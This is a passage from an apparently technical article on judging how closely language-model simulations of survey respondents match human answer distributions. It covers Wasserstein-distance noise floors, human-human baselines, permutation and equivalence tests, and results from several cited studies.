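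In the study's other results too, matching another half of the respondents is different from predicting perfectly. On differences between full-time workers and unemployed people, GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning had a correlation of 0.51 with half the respondents, close to the 0.55 between halves, but a perfect prediction would reach about 0.74. The human halves were easy to match because the sample included only 51 unemployed people. For average answers, the halves correlated at 0.98 and the model at 0.71, so nearly all of that shortfall was the model's error.

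### Noise inflates small distances most

The noise floor is the bias when the true distance is zero, but the bias depends on the true distance. When we compare 30 people with 30 runs of Model A, the measured distance averages about 0.58, only 0.03 above the true 0.55. Between two groups of 30 people, where the true distance is zero, the measured distance would average 0.33.

The bias is small because Model A's CDF differs from the people's at every boundary. When the true gap is large compared with the noise, noise makes the measured gap too big about as often as too small, and these errors cancel. They stop cancelling only when the noise is large enough to reverse the sign of the gap, because the distance then counts the reversed gap as positive.

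Subtracting the floor from a measured distance therefore overcorrects when the true distance is large. Here it would give 0.58 − 0.33 = 0.25, less than half the true distance. Papp and Sherlock (2022), in *Bounds on Wasserstein distances between continuous distributions using independent samples*, prove that subtracting the distance between two equal-sized samples from one population gives, on average, a lower bound on the true distance. Their main results are about W2, but the same argument works for W1. A positive remainder is evidence of a real difference, but it doesn't measure the size of that difference.

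They also show that for squared W2, subtracting the squared distance between the two same-population samples can give a value that is, on average, an upper bound. This requires continuous distributions, one of which is more spread out than the other in a particular sense. They expect that researchers will rarely be able to verify that condition, and answers on a five-point scale aren't continuous.

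### More questions at once, slower convergence

Comparing several answers jointly can show whether a model combines opinions as people do, but it also increases the distance that sampling noise alone produces. For continuous data, the distance between a sample of n and its population shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/2) in one dimension, and generally to n^(−1/d) in d dimensions when d is more than two. In two dimensions, it shrinks only slightly more slowly than in one.

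| Dimensions | Times as many people needed to halve the floor |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 |
| 5 | 32 |
| 10 | 1,024 |

In a space with many dimensions, a sample leaves most regions empty, which statisticians call the curse of dimensionality. An answer in one sample is therefore likely to be some distance from even the nearest answer in another.

Survey answers usually come from a fixed list, and for these the rate stays at n^(−1/2) however many questions there are, according to Panaretos and Zemel. But the number of possible combinations of answers grows so quickly with the number of questions that the distance can still be large at realistic sample sizes. Five five-point questions have 3,125 combinations. If all were equally likely, two samples of 100 people would share only about three. If any two different combinations count as 1 unit apart, the distance between the samples would be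 about 0.97 out of a possible 1, even though both come from the same population.

Hung simulated a milder version, in which each profile had one to six attributes with three levels each. The average distance between two samples from the same population rose with the number of attributes. Hung suggests that this bias may have affected a 2017 study by Lupu and colleagues, which introduced the earth mover's distance to political science. In that study, economic development was associated with a worse match between citizens and politicians when the researchers compared seven issues jointly, but not when they used a single left-right scale.

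People's answers to different questions are often related, which makes the problem less severe. *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures* (Weed and Bach, 2017) shows that the rate depends on the effective dimension of the data, which can be much lower than the number of variables. If people's answers to ten questions mostly reflect their position on one or two underlying issues, samples will converge faster than the ten-dimensional rate implies. The sliced Wasserstein distance also avoids the slow rate, because it compares the data along one line at a time.

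### Why the ordinary bootstrap fails at zero

Researchers often measure uncertainty with the bootstrap. They resample each group many times, recalculate the distance each time and report the range that contains 95% of the results. Hung lists 14 applications of the distance, mostly from political science. Three used or recommended bootstrap intervals, and nine did not account for sampling noise.

Bootstrap intervals don't show whether a distance is distinguishable from zero. Two samples of 100 people from one population are 0.18 apart on average. Resampling both groups keeps the chance differences between them and adds new ones, so the resampled distances average about 0.26. These distances are almost never exactly zero, so an interval made from them will nearly always exclude zero, even though the true distance is zero.

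The standard bootstrap correction for bias doesn't fix this. It doubles the measured distance and subtracts the average resampled distance, which on average gives 2 × 0.18 − 0.26, or about 0.11 using the unrounded values. It can also give a negative distance, which is impossible. If the two samples were only 0.08 apart, the resampled distances would still average at least 0.18, so the corrected distance would be −0.02 or lower.

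Larger samples make all these distances smaller but don't make the ordinary bootstrap valid. Sommerfeld and Munk attribute its failure to the sharp corner at zero in the absolute value function. The ordinary bootstrap works for quantities that respond smoothly to small changes in the data. At the corner, a small change in either direction increases the distance, so resampling around a measured gap doesn't reproduce how samples vary around a true gap of zero.

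Model A's CDF differs from the people's at all four boundaries, so with large samples the corner doesn't matter and a bootstrap interval around 0.55 is reasonable. But the interval can be unreliable if the two CDFs are equal at even one boundary, and a model that closely matches people is likely to have such boundaries.

Sommerfeld and Munk show that drawing smaller resamples solves the problem in theory if their size grows more slowly than that of the original samples, but the researcher still has to choose the size. To test only whether two groups could come from one population, the researcher can avoid that choice with a permutation test, which pools the groups' answers and repeatedly divides them at random into groups of the original sizes.

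## Ways to build a human-human baseline

Measuring a human-human baseline requires a second set of human answers, which researchers can get by surveying new people, splitting one dataset at random, drawing bootstrap resamples from it, or asking the same people again. Some papers report a model's distance from people without measuring this baseline. Saxena and colleagues, for example, set the human distance to 0 by definition, because any dataset is identical to itself.

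| Design | Differences it captures | Differences it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| New people, new survey | Sampling noise, recruitment, timing, attention | None of these, but it mixes them together |
| Random halves | Sampling noise | Recruitment, timing, attention |
| Bootstrap resamples | Sampling noise, imitated by reusing answers | Recruitment, timing, attention |
| Same people asked twice | Wavering, lapses of attention, changes of mind | Recruitment and most sampling noise |

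### Random halves

Splitting a dataset takes little work. The researcher randomly splits the respondents in half, computes the distance between the halves, and averages the result over many splits. All respondents were recruited the same way and took the same survey, so the halves differ only by chance, even in their share of careless answers.

This method was used on generated text before the recent wave of simulated surveys. *What Comes Next?* (Giulianelli, Baan and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a model's translations, simplified sentences, stories and conversational replies vary as much as people's. Because a text has no position on a scale, the paper scored how much two texts differ in wording, grammar or meaning, from 0 to 1. For each prompt, it then used W1 to compare the distribution of differences between pairs of human texts with the distribution of differences between model texts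 and human texts.

To interpret the result, they added a "human control group". They drew two separate samples from the human texts for the same prompt and computed W1 between the differences within one sample and the differences within the other. Most ways of sampling from the models, which included GPT-2 for stories, gave average distances below 0.1, but the distances for the human control groups were even smaller. The conversation task had no control group because each conversation had only five human replies, too few to divide into two samples.

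Giulianelli and colleagues also warn that a person asked to write several different texts may vary them artificially. Two or three people wrote the five replies to each conversation, so splitting the replies by text could have put the same writer in both groups.

Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, built a human-human baseline for a study of everyday reasoning. Participants read short stories about sports tournaments and estimated, for example, how strong an athlete was, giving five ratings per question to express their uncertainty. The researchers split the participants into halves 1,000 times, keeping each person's five ratings together. Splitting the individual ratings instead would have put most people in both halves and made the halves look too similar.

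Their halves were small, however. In the first experiment, 78 people each read a third of the stories, so each story had about 26 readers, or 13 per half. In the third experiment, 20 people read every story, so each half had 10.

Repeating the split doesn't make up for having too few people. In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Cummins split 85 people into halves 2,000 times. The result therefore doesn't depend on any single split, but it still depends on the same 85 people. The halves were also smaller than the simulated samples, which made the baseline too lenient.

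A larger dataset allows matching sample sizes. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) divided each of three American surveys into a development half and a test half. They repeatedly drew a reference sample from the test half and compared it with both the simulated respondents and an equally large human sample from the development half. Any peculiarity of the reference sample therefore affected both comparisons. They measured energy distances and correlations between answers instead of W1, but the design would work for W1 too.

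### Bootstrap resamples

A bootstrap baseline resamples the whole human dataset at its original size. Its level depends on which samples the researcher compares. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (Kolluri, Wu et al., 2025) compared each of 100 resamples of the human answers with the original sample. *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior* (Na, Zhu et al., 2026) compared two resampled human datasets with each other, keeping the sample sizes of the original experiments.

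Two resamples are about 1.4 times as far apart as one resample is from the original, because both contain resampling noise. The comparison by Na and colleagues therefore estimates the distance between two groups of people of the observed size. The benchmark used by Kolluri and colleagues is stricter than they describe. They say a model that beats it is as close to the human answers as another sample would be, but another sample would usually be farther away.

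Their published benchmark for experiments that the model had not seen in training is also surprisingly high, at 0.125 on a scale from 0 to 1. On this scale, the average distance between n answers and a resample of them is at most about 0.4/√n. The full dataset averages about 335 participants per experimental condition, which gives a limit of 0.022. A distance of 0.125 would require samples of about ten people or fewer. The calculation probably used far fewer answers than the experiments collected, or differed from the published description. Either way, 0.125 is much too lenient a standard for experiments of this size.

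Resampling also can't supply opinions that the original sample missed. If nobody in the sample strongly disagreed, nobody in any resample will either.

### The same people asked twice

Asking the same people the same questions again measures how consistent each person's answers are. In one survey that Bang and colleagues used, 622 American online workers answered 14 political questions on seven-point scales, and most answered again ten days later. In 8.1% of cases, the two answers were on opposite sides of the midpoint.

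Researchers can ask a simulated respondent the same question twice and see whether it changes its answer as often as people do. With Qwen3.8-27B, simulated respondents changed sides in 14.9% to 18.1% of cases when researchers used the standard methods for making them more varied. With Gemma 4, nearly every type of simulated respondent changed sides less often than people did. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, GPT-5.4's simulated respondents were also more consistent than people, with a test-retest reliability of 0.93, compared with 0.78 in published human studies.

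A person's own consistency is a useful standard for predictions about that person. *Probable but Not Valid* describes an earlier project that simulated 1,052 specific Americans and scored each simulation against that person's own consistency. We can't expect a model to predict someone's answers better than their own earlier answers do, unless it can filter out their inconsistency.

A retest is less useful for comparing response distributions, because opposite changes cancel. If 4% of people switch from "agree" to "disagree" and another 4% do the reverse, the Wasserstein distance is zero. Much of the sampling noise also cancels, because both datasets contain the same people. For 100 people answering the five-point question, two independent groups would be 0.18 apart on average. In a retest, the distance would be only about 0.11 if, for each point on the scale, whether a person answered at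 or below it correlated at 0.6 between the two occasions. A model held to the retest distance would have to match the original group more closely than a new group of people would on average.

The delay between the two surveys also affects the result. After a short delay, people may remember their earlier answers, while after a long one, more of them will have changed their minds. Bang and colleagues note that a retest counts real changes of opinion as unreliability, so it understates how reliably people report their views. Some people also drop out between surveys, so the comparison should include only those who answered both times.

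Many studies have no retest data. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026), which simulated Europeans' attitudes to retirement, used one existing set of answers and lists this among its limitations.

### The case for collecting a second dataset

When researchers want a simulated survey to replace a new human survey, the natural comparison is with such a survey. It would differ from the old survey by more than chance because it would reach different people, run in a different week, and attract a different share of careless respondents. Halves and resamples of the old survey include none of these differences, however many researchers draw.

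The omission matters more as surveys grow. Suppose a second survey recruits people slightly differently, which moves 10% of all answers to the five-point question from 2 to 3. The table gives the average distance between two random halves of the first survey and between the two surveys.

| People in each survey | Two halves of the first survey | The two surveys |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
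| 1,000 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| 10,000 | 0.03 | 0.11 |

With 100 people, noise hides the difference in recruitment, and the halves are farther apart than the surveys because each half has only 50 people. With 10,000 people, the halves are nearly identical, but the surveys are still 0.11 apart. If random halves were the baseline, a model 0.08 from the first survey would look much worse than people, even though it was closer to that survey than a repeat survey would be.

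Collecting a second set of human responses is expensive because it requires new participants, so researchers who do this often repeat only some of the questions. A single repeat also gives only one measurement of the distance between two surveys. Another repeat might be much closer to the original or much farther from it, so estimating the typical distance would take several.

A second dataset also doesn't show why the groups differ. If the distance is larger than expected from sampling noise, the cause could be recruitment, timing, attention or something else. Separating these causes would require further surveys that change one thing at a time.

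Random halves are the better choice when the model is used for a narrower task. For example, a pollster who has interviewed half of a panel might want a model to fill in the other half's answers. Recruitment and timing are the same for both halves, so a baseline that included differences in them would be too easy to meet. If the model is supposed to replace future surveys, a second collection is worth the cost, and the distance between random halves still helps show how much of the baseline is noise.

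### A study with a second collection

Kamath and colleagues collected a baseline of this kind for their study of everyday likelihood judgements. They started with an older set of reasoning problems, each of which gives a situation and two possible causes or effects. They took 105 problems about effects and split each into two items, one per effect, for a total of 210. For example, one item described a drought in a region and asked people to rate how likely it was that the crops perished. Other items asked about other effects, such as contaminated water.

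The researchers recruited 328 native English speakers in Britain, the United States and Canada through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. After five practice items with feedback, each person rated up to 30 items on a slider from 0 to 100, with a guide that put the numbers into words, such as "likely" for 66 to 84. The researchers mixed five attention checks in with the items and excluded anyone who failed more than one. This left a median of 28 ratings per item.

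People agreed most about events they considered very likely or very unlikely, and least about those in between, where they didn't closely agree on any item. They also took somewhat longer on items they disagreed about more (correlation 0.31). Kamath and colleagues take this as evidence that the disagreement came from the items' difficulty, not from noise.

For the baseline, 30 new participants rated 30 randomly chosen items using the same procedure. Another 30 participants rated the same items with the question reworded to resemble the models' prompt. The average ratings from the two rounds had rank correlations of 0.98 and 0.97 with the original ratings.

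The eight reasoning models, all released in 2025, included GPT-5, Gemini 3, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1. Each answered every item 30 times at its default temperature, using the same verbal guide to the scale. The paper plots W1 for each item but doesn't print the values. In the plots, every model is much farther from the original raters than the new raters are.

The models came closest to the human responses on events that people thought very likely or very unlikely, and were farthest away in the middle of the scale. The second human group was about equally close throughout. The baseline is most informative in the middle of the scale because it shows that disagreement among people does not necessarily produce large distances between groups.

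Two features of the models' ratings help explain the pattern. The models rarely gave ratings near the middle, although GPT-5 did so more often than the others. Their ratings also varied too little. On all 210 items, Gemini 3's ratings were less spread out than the original raters', whereas the two human groups had similar spreads.

Kamath and colleagues tried several remedies on the 30 baseline items:

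- **Temperature.** Higher settings brought some models closer to people, at the cost of the degenerate output described earlier.
- **Personas.** They gave the model a different description for each of its 30 answers, such as a 23-year-old barista in Ottawa who is saving to travel, or a summary of someone's personality. This sometimes added a little variation, but never as much as people showed.
- **More reasoning.** Changing the reasoning effort from low to high made no significant difference to the median rating for any model on any item.
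- **Ensembling.** Pooling the answers of all eight models reduced the distance but did not bring it down to the human baseline.

Some benefit from pooling the eight models' answers is expected, because the pool can never be farther from people than the models are on average. The pool also had less sampling noise, with about 240 answers per item compared with 30 in the second human group. It was still farther from people than the second human group was, which is strong evidence of a real difference.

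### What 30 raters can detect

Kamath and colleagues also ran Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) tests, which found no significant difference between the original raters and either new group on any item. But with so few raters, the test can detect only large differences. If each group has 30 people, the CDFs must be at least 11/30 (about 37 percentage points) apart somewhere on the scale for the difference to be significant at the 5% level.

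Model A never gives an extreme answer, but its largest CDF gap from the people is only 20 points, so a KS test on 30 people and 30 runs of Model A would detect a significant difference less than one time in ten. Lowering the test's significance threshold to a gap of 10 points would take about 370 people in each group.

Thirty non-significant results are more reassuring than one, since a moderate shift on every item would probably have produced a significant result for at least one of them. But the same 30 people evidently rated all the items in each new round, so the tests aren't independent. A difference limited to a few items could easily have gone unnoticed.

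The high rank correlations don't show that the human groups were interchangeable either, because they depend only on the order of the items' average ratings. W1 between the human groups would also reflect a shift in all the ratings or a change in their spread, but it includes sampling noise. For an item with bell-shaped ratings and a standard deviation of 20 points, two groups of this size would be about 7 points apart by chance. The study therefore shows convincingly that the models were farther from the original raters than other people were, but it gives weaker evidence that the human groups were interchangeable.

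### What has to match

A human-human baseline is a fair standard for a model only if the two human groups differ in the ways a new survey would differ from the original, and the model is tested on the same task.

**Wording and scale.** The reworded round in the study by Kamath and colleagues checked the effect of wording, because the models' prompt differed slightly from the question people saw. A difference in preparation remained, since people practised using the scale and received feedback, while the models had only the written guide. Some of the models' distance from people might therefore come from using the numbers differently. All answers, human and model, must also be processed in the same way. Wong and colleagues grouped ratings from 0 to 100 into ten bins before computing W1, which hides any differences between ratings in the same bin.

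**Population.** Two groups recruited from the same website may match each other closely and still differ from the public. The distance between them is a suitable baseline for judging how well a model simulates that website's users, but not how well it represents the public. One survey that Bang and colleagues used came from online workers, and another came from a national random sample. Treating these as two samples of the same population would mix sampling noise with real differences between the groups.

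A human-human baseline computed from small groups is too lenient for large ones. In the comparisons by Czolgowski and Iyasele, the confidence interval around a model's distance was about 0.30 wide for groups of around ten people and less than 0.05 wide for groups of more than 300. The best solution is to include as many people in the second human group as there are independent model answers, and to compare both with the same reference sample.

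**Exclusions.** Removing careless respondents from only one dataset creates a difference between the groups. Suppose a quarter of the people answering the five-point question chose at random. Removing them from only one survey would put the two response distributions about 0.08 apart, even with unlimited respondents. Model answers need an equally explicit exclusion rule. When a model refused or gave nonsense on any question, Cummins dropped all of that simulated respondent's answers, so the distances describe only the usable output.

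### When the second group really is different

A large distance between two human groups makes a poor model look acceptable. Suppose a second survey of the five-point question happens to recruit more supporters of the proposal, and its answers have the same distribution as Model B's. The two surveys are then 0.55 apart. Model A is also 0.55 from the first survey, so by this standard it is as close to the first survey as another group of people is, even though none of its answers express strong opinions.

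Comparing the model with both surveys helps expose the problem. Model A is 0.70 from the second survey, so it doesn't resemble those people either, whereas a model that gave the average of the two surveys' shares would be only 0.275 from each. It also helps to break the distances down. The second survey differs from the first mainly because its answers are higher, while Model A differs because its answers vary too little. An ordinary difference in level between surveys doesn't justify the model's lack of variation.

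Before using a human-human distance as a baseline, a researcher should compare it with the noise floor for groups of the same sizes. If the distance is much larger than the noise floor, the groups differ by more than chance. A difference that a new survey would also have, such as a normal change in who responds, belongs in the baseline. If one group received a different question or came from another population, the researcher needs a different baseline.

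A baseline can be equally lenient when the groups are too small, even if they don't really differ. Cummins also compared how well one half of the 85 people and the simulated samples predicted the correlation between two psychological scales in the other half. The median error between human halves was 0.24, almost as large as the full-sample correlation of 0.26. Because this standard was so weak and the simulation had so many versions, at least one version beat the human half in 99.7% of the splits.

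### People who predict other people's answers

Some studies compare models with human forecasters, who predict how a group will answer or how an experiment will turn out. Cummins describes one in which GPT-4 estimated 476 effects from 70 survey experiments. Its estimates correlated at 0.85 with the real results, and it did at least as well as the human forecasters.

Human forecasts set a different standard from a human-human baseline, because forecasters need to know about other people, while survey respondents only report their own views. A forecast that everyone would answer 3 on the five-point question would be 0.95 from the population. Model A would be much closer than that, but still much farther from the population than a second sample of 1,000 people. A forecaster who knew the exact shares would usually be closer than a second sample.

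A baseline from a second group of respondents is easy to confuse with one from forecasters, who predict what respondents will say. Kamath and colleagues describe their baseline as showing how well other people can approximate the original ratings, but their new participants rated how likely the events were without seeing or guessing anyone else's answers. If a model beats forecasters, that is a good reason to consult it when the alternative is expert opinion. Whether it can replace respondents depends on how it compares with a second group of respondents.

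## How to decide whether a model's gap is small enough

After measuring a model's distance from people and the distance between two groups of people, a researcher still needs a rule for deciding whether the model is close enough. Researchers use several rules, and the same model can pass one and fail another because a pass means something different under each.

### Inside the human-human interval

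One rule compares the model's distance with the range of distances between groups of people. The researcher measures many human-human distances, for example between random halves of a dataset, and finds the value q95 that 95% of them do not exceed. The model passes if

W1(model, people) ≤ q95

A pass means a distance as large as the model's would not be unusual between two groups of people of the sizes compared. A model far from the population can still pass, because q95 depends heavily on those sizes. The table shows q95 for the five-point question when both groups come from the same population, and how Model A (with as many runs as people) and a uniform guess would usually fare. The uniform guess, which gives 20% to every answer, is only 0.25 from the population.

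| People in each group | q95 | Model A | Uniform guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.62 | passes | passes |
| 100 | 0.34 | fails | passes |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | fails | fails |

With 30 people in each group, a model that never gives an extreme answer passes more than half the time. With 100 people in each group, the rule rejects Model A but still usually passes the guess.

### A ratio of distances

Another rule divides the model's distance by the human-human distance:

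ratio = W1(model, people) / W1(people, other people)

A ratio of 3 means the model is three times as far from the people as another group of people is. Hung lists a 2024 study in which Carella and Eggers used such a ratio to compare legislators' birthplaces with where the population lives. They divided each observed distance by the average distance for 500 randomly drawn legislatures.

The ratio is easy to understand, but it changes with the sample size even when the model stays the same. If the denominator is the noise floor, Model A's ratio is about 1.8 with 30 people in each group, 3.0 with 100 and 9.6 with 1,000, and it would keep growing with larger samples. A second survey that really differs from the first gives a more stable denominator. If the two populations surveyed were 0.10 apart, for example, Model A's ratio would settle at 5.5 as the samples grew.

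Ratios are also unreliable on questions where people nearly all agree, because the denominator is close to zero. A few such questions can dominate an average of ratios. Averaging the distances over all questions before dividing reduces this problem.

### A score between two anchors

An anchored score places the model between an uninformed guess and a second human dataset:

score = 100 × (D_guess − D_model) / (D_guess − D_human)

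Each D is a distance from the human answers. A model scores 0 if it is as far from those answers as the guess is, and 100 if it is as close as a second human dataset. Scores can fall below 0 or exceed 100.

Na and colleagues used this score to test whether descriptions of people's past behaviour help a model simulate new experiments. One language model read records of earlier players and rated their behavioural traits, such as how sharply they cut their contributions after others behaved badly. Another model received these trait profiles and played the same kind of game under new rules, and the researchers compared its results with those of new human players. In the public-goods games, players pay into a shared pot. In the bargaining games, three players trade chips that each player values differently. In the money-request games, players request a sum and can earn a bonus that depends on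 the other player's request.

| Score | Public goods | Bargaining | Money requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile with the best single trait | 65.5 | 77.5 | 73.5 |
| Profile with every trait | 62.5 | 53.1 | 70.8 |
| Best general-purpose personas | 18.6 | 50.8 | 37.1 |
| No profile | −1.0 | 40.5 | 12.2 |

In the public-goods games, a profile with a single trait closed about two thirds of the gap between the guess and a second human dataset. Without a profile, the model did no better than the guess. With profiles built from the money-request games, it did much worse, scoring −68.0 in the public-goods games.

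Comparing scores between games is harder because the anchors differ. The public-goods results came from 250 games under 40 sets of rules, so each human distribution contained about six games. Two groups of six differ a lot by chance, which makes 100 a lenient standard. The money-request results had more than 200 choices per group. The guess is a single expected value in the public-goods games, but a spread of random actions in the other two.

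The published intervals also leave out uncertainty about the anchors, because Na and colleagues held both fixed when they resampled the results. Resampling adds noise to the model's distance, which probably explains why the public-goods score of 65.5 is near the top of its interval, 37.6 to 68.1.

A high score can also hide errors if the distances are computed on responses pooled from different situations. In the money-request games, Na and colleagues pooled all the payoff schemes that shared a bonus rule. When they instead compared each simulated request with human choices under the same payoff scheme, the model did better without a profile. The profiles had improved the overall mix of requests but not the predictions for particular schemes.

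### When the anchors are too close together

On the five-point question, the uniform guess is 0.25 from the population and two samples of 100 people are 0.18 apart, so the score's denominator is only about 0.07. A small change in either distance therefore changes the score a lot. The table uses distances from the population for both the uniform guess and Model A.

| People in each sample | D_human | Model A's score |
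|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.331 | about +370 |
| 100 | 0.181 | about −435 |
| 1,000 | 0.057 | about −156 |

With 30 people, the guess is closer to the population than two human samples are to each other. This makes the denominator negative, so Model A scores +370 even though it is worse than the guess. Measuring the guess against a sample instead of the population would raise its distance to about 0.29 with 100 people and 0.35 with 30. The denominators would then be positive but still small, at 0.11 and 0.02.

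Relying on a single pair of human samples makes the problem worse. Two samples of 100 people each could easily be 0.10 or 0.27 apart. If we again use the population distances, Model A would score −200 in the first case and +1,500 in the second.

The lower anchor is still worth reporting because it shows that a uniform guess is closer to the human responses than Model A is, which neither a human-human interval nor a ratio would have shown. A researcher can report how far the model, the uniform guess and a second human sample each are from the human responses, and calculate a score only when the guess is much farther away than the second human sample.

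The opposite problem arises when nearly everyone agrees, because a uniform guess is then very easy to beat. Suppose 95% of people answer 1 and the rest answer 2. The uniform guess is 1.95 from the human distribution, and two samples of 100 people are about 0.02 apart. A model that always answers 2 scores 52, even though only 5% of people chose that answer. A better lower anchor for such questions is a crude prediction based on some information, such as people's answers to similar questions.

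### Hung's permutation test

The rules so far compare the model with a separate human-human distance, which may come from groups of the wrong size. Hung instead estimates the noise from the comparison itself:

1. Compute W1 between the n human answers and the m model answers.
2. Pool all n + m answers.
3. Shuffle the pool, divide it into groups of n and m, and compute W1 between them.
4. Repeat the shuffle B times.
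5. Calculate the share of shuffles that produced a distance at least as large as the real one.

The p-value counts the real arrangement as one of the possibilities, so it can never be zero:

p = (1 + number of shuffles with W1 ≥ observed W1) / (B + 1)

If people and the model share one response distribution, every way of assigning the labels "human" and "model" to the responses is equally likely. A real distance larger than nearly all the distances computed with shuffled labels is therefore evidence that the distributions differ. Hung proves that testing at the 5% level gives a false positive at most 5% of the time, whatever the sample sizes.

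Hung also subtracts the average shuffled distance from the observed one to get an excess distance, and sets negative values to zero. For 100 people and 100 runs of Model A, the shuffled distances average about 0.15. This is less than the 0.18 between two groups of 100 people because half the pool is Model A's less varied answers. The excess is about 0.40, which Hung presents as a description, not an estimate of the true distance. The true distance here is 0.55.

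When the data are shuffled, all answers from one person must move as a group, and so must all repeated runs of one persona.

Hung checked the method by simulation, with 500 shuffles per test. When both groups came from the same distribution, the test reported a difference in 4.4% to 5.1% of simulations, close to the intended 5%. In two-dimensional data where the groups had the same average, it detected a difference 24% of the time when one group's standard deviation was 83% of the other's, 48% when it was 77%, and 99% when it was 64%. It detected a slight increase in polarisation only 7.8% of the time. These rates would change with the sample size. Maillard and Saumard (2026) derive general bounds on the power of permutation tests for finite samples, including a test based on the Wasserstein distance, in *Concentration of the bootstrap empirical process, with applications to statistical inference*.

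Hong and colleagues had already proposed permutation tests for multiple-choice answers. Their statistic compares how many people and how many model runs chose each option, so it doesn't need an order or distance between options. They tested GPT-3.5-Turbo, now a very old model, on 498 contentious OpinionQA questions, telling it which demographic group to answer for. In every group, the test found a significant difference on at least 75% of the questions. Differences were most common where people disagreed most. Hong and colleagues describe the method as a way to show that a model is *not* representative, and a significant result can't show more than that.

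### Six published experiments with a permutation test

Hung, Midha and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences*, applied the permutation test to six published conjoint experiments, which had 13 separate setups in total. In a conjoint experiment, people choose between two profiles that differ in several attributes at once. One of the six showed pairs of would-be immigrants who differed in education, profession, language skills, country of origin and other respects.

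The researchers simulated a counterpart for each participant, with the same demographic description and the same pairs of profiles. They used five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and avoided reasoning models to keep costs down. All five are well behind the best current models. The researchers then computed the Wasserstein distance between the profiles that people and models chose, with a ground distance proportional to the number of attributes on which two profiles differ.

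| Experiment | Choices per distinct profile | Result for whole profiles |
|---|---|---|
| Climate agreements | 12.1 | All models failed |
| Housing | 2.9 | All models failed |
| Women in politics | 2.6–2.9 | Most failed; Llama 3.2 passed at temperature 0.5 |
| Climate migration | 1.9 | All models passed |
| Immigration | 1.1 | All models failed |
| Candidate gender | 1.0 | All passed at temperature 0.5; some failed at 0 or 1 |

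Over all models, setups and temperatures there were 165 comparisons. In 121 of them (73%), the test found a significant difference.

The failures are more informative than the passes. In the candidate-gender experiment, nearly every chosen profile was unique, with about 7,868 choices spread over 7,867 profiles in one setup. When data are this sparse, the shuffled distances are large too, so a real difference is hard to detect, and Hung and colleagues warn that a pass is not evidence of equivalence. Every model failed on the much denser climate-agreement data, with p below 0.001. Every model also failed on the immigration data, which were nearly as sparse as the candidate-gender data, so the models' choices must have differed markedly from people's.

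When the researchers looked at one attribute at a time, all five models passed in all 13 setups. But a model can choose highly skilled immigrants, and immigrants from each country, as often as people do and still weigh skill against country of origin differently. Conjoint experiments are designed to measure such trade-offs, so a researcher who checked only single attributes would have missed the most important failure.

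The single-attribute tests were also very easy to pass. One required the Hellinger distance between human and model shares, which ranges from 0 to 1, to be below 0.3. If people choose one of two levels 60% of the time and a model chooses at random, the distance is only 0.07. The other test required a correlation above 0.7 between human and model shares across all levels of all attributes. Levels of a two-level attribute tend to have larger shares than levels of a ten-level one, so even random choices could produce a high correlation.

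No model met the study's standard for matching individual participants' choices. But people don't always repeat their own choices, and without a retest it is unclear how many participants would have met that standard themselves.

### Why "no significant difference" is not equivalence

A test of this kind assumes that the two distributions are equal and checks for evidence against that assumption. With little data, it often fails to find such evidence even when the distributions differ. For Model B, whose answers are 0.55 steps too high on average, a permutation test with 30 people and 30 runs would miss the difference more than half the time. With 100 of each, it would detect the difference about nine times in ten.

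A researcher who hopes that a model will pass therefore has an incentive to collect fewer human answers. But with very large samples, such as 10,000 people and 10,000 runs, a model only 0.05 from the population would usually fail, although few users of a survey would care about a twentieth of a step on the answer scale.

Equivalence tests reverse the burden of proof. They start from the assumption that the gap is too large, and the model passes only if the data rule this out. The researcher first chooses an equivalence margin δ, the largest acceptable gap. For a difference between averages, the usual method is a pair of one-sided tests at the 5% level, and the model passes if

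the 90% confidence interval for (model average − human average) lies between −δ and +δ

Small samples produce wide intervals, so they now make passing harder. Suppose the margin for the five-point question is 0.20. Model A's average is only 0.05 too high, but with 100 people and 100 runs the interval extends about 0.22 on either side of the estimate, so Model A fails. With 1,000 of each, the interval extends only 0.07, and Model A usually passes.

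This pass is correct, but only for the average. Model A still never gives an extreme answer. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (2026) argues that a claim of validity must name the quantity it concerns, and that the margin should come from the intended use and be in the same units as that quantity.

The same paper describes another way a poor simulation can pass. Researchers often want to measure how much an intervention, such as a persuasive message, changes people's answers. A simulation that ignores the message has an effect of zero. If the human effect is 0.03 and the margin is 0.05, this simulation passes, given enough data. Distances have the same problem. With a margin of 0.30, the uniform guess would pass on the five-point question. Before testing a model, a researcher should check that an uninformed guess would fail.

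### Where margins come from

Some papers propose a standard margin. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) suggests 0.01 for differences between human and model effects when answers run from 0 to 1. This margin is so strict that, if answers have a standard deviation of 0.25, the test needs about 6,800 human answers and as many model answers in each experimental condition, even if the two estimated effects are identical. Few experiments are that large, and many uses don't require such precision.

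*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) derives the margin from human variation instead. Its method is for annotation tasks, in which several people label the same items. It measures how well the annotators agree, replaces one of them at a time with a language model, and tests whether average agreement stays within a margin based on how much agreement varies among people. This ties the margin to differences that researchers already tolerate, but the test is easier to pass when the annotators are careless or few, just as small groups make a human-human baseline lenient.

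Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, fixed the margins before collecting any model data, so the results could not have influenced them. The study put groups of language-model agents through classic economic games and compared them with published human averages. The margins were 0.05 for offers in bargaining games, 0.07 for trust games and 0.10 for contributions to a shared pot, all as fractions of the amount available. Bin Tareaf posted them publicly on August 15, 2026, about three hours before the first run.

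In the first round of the shared-pot game, people contribute about half of what they have, and eight of the 11 models with enough data made equivalent contributions. By round ten, human contributions typically fall to about 15%, and none of the models' contributions were equivalent. Seven models contributed more at the end than at the start. In a game where one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other can reject the offer, one model of 12 matched the average human offer.

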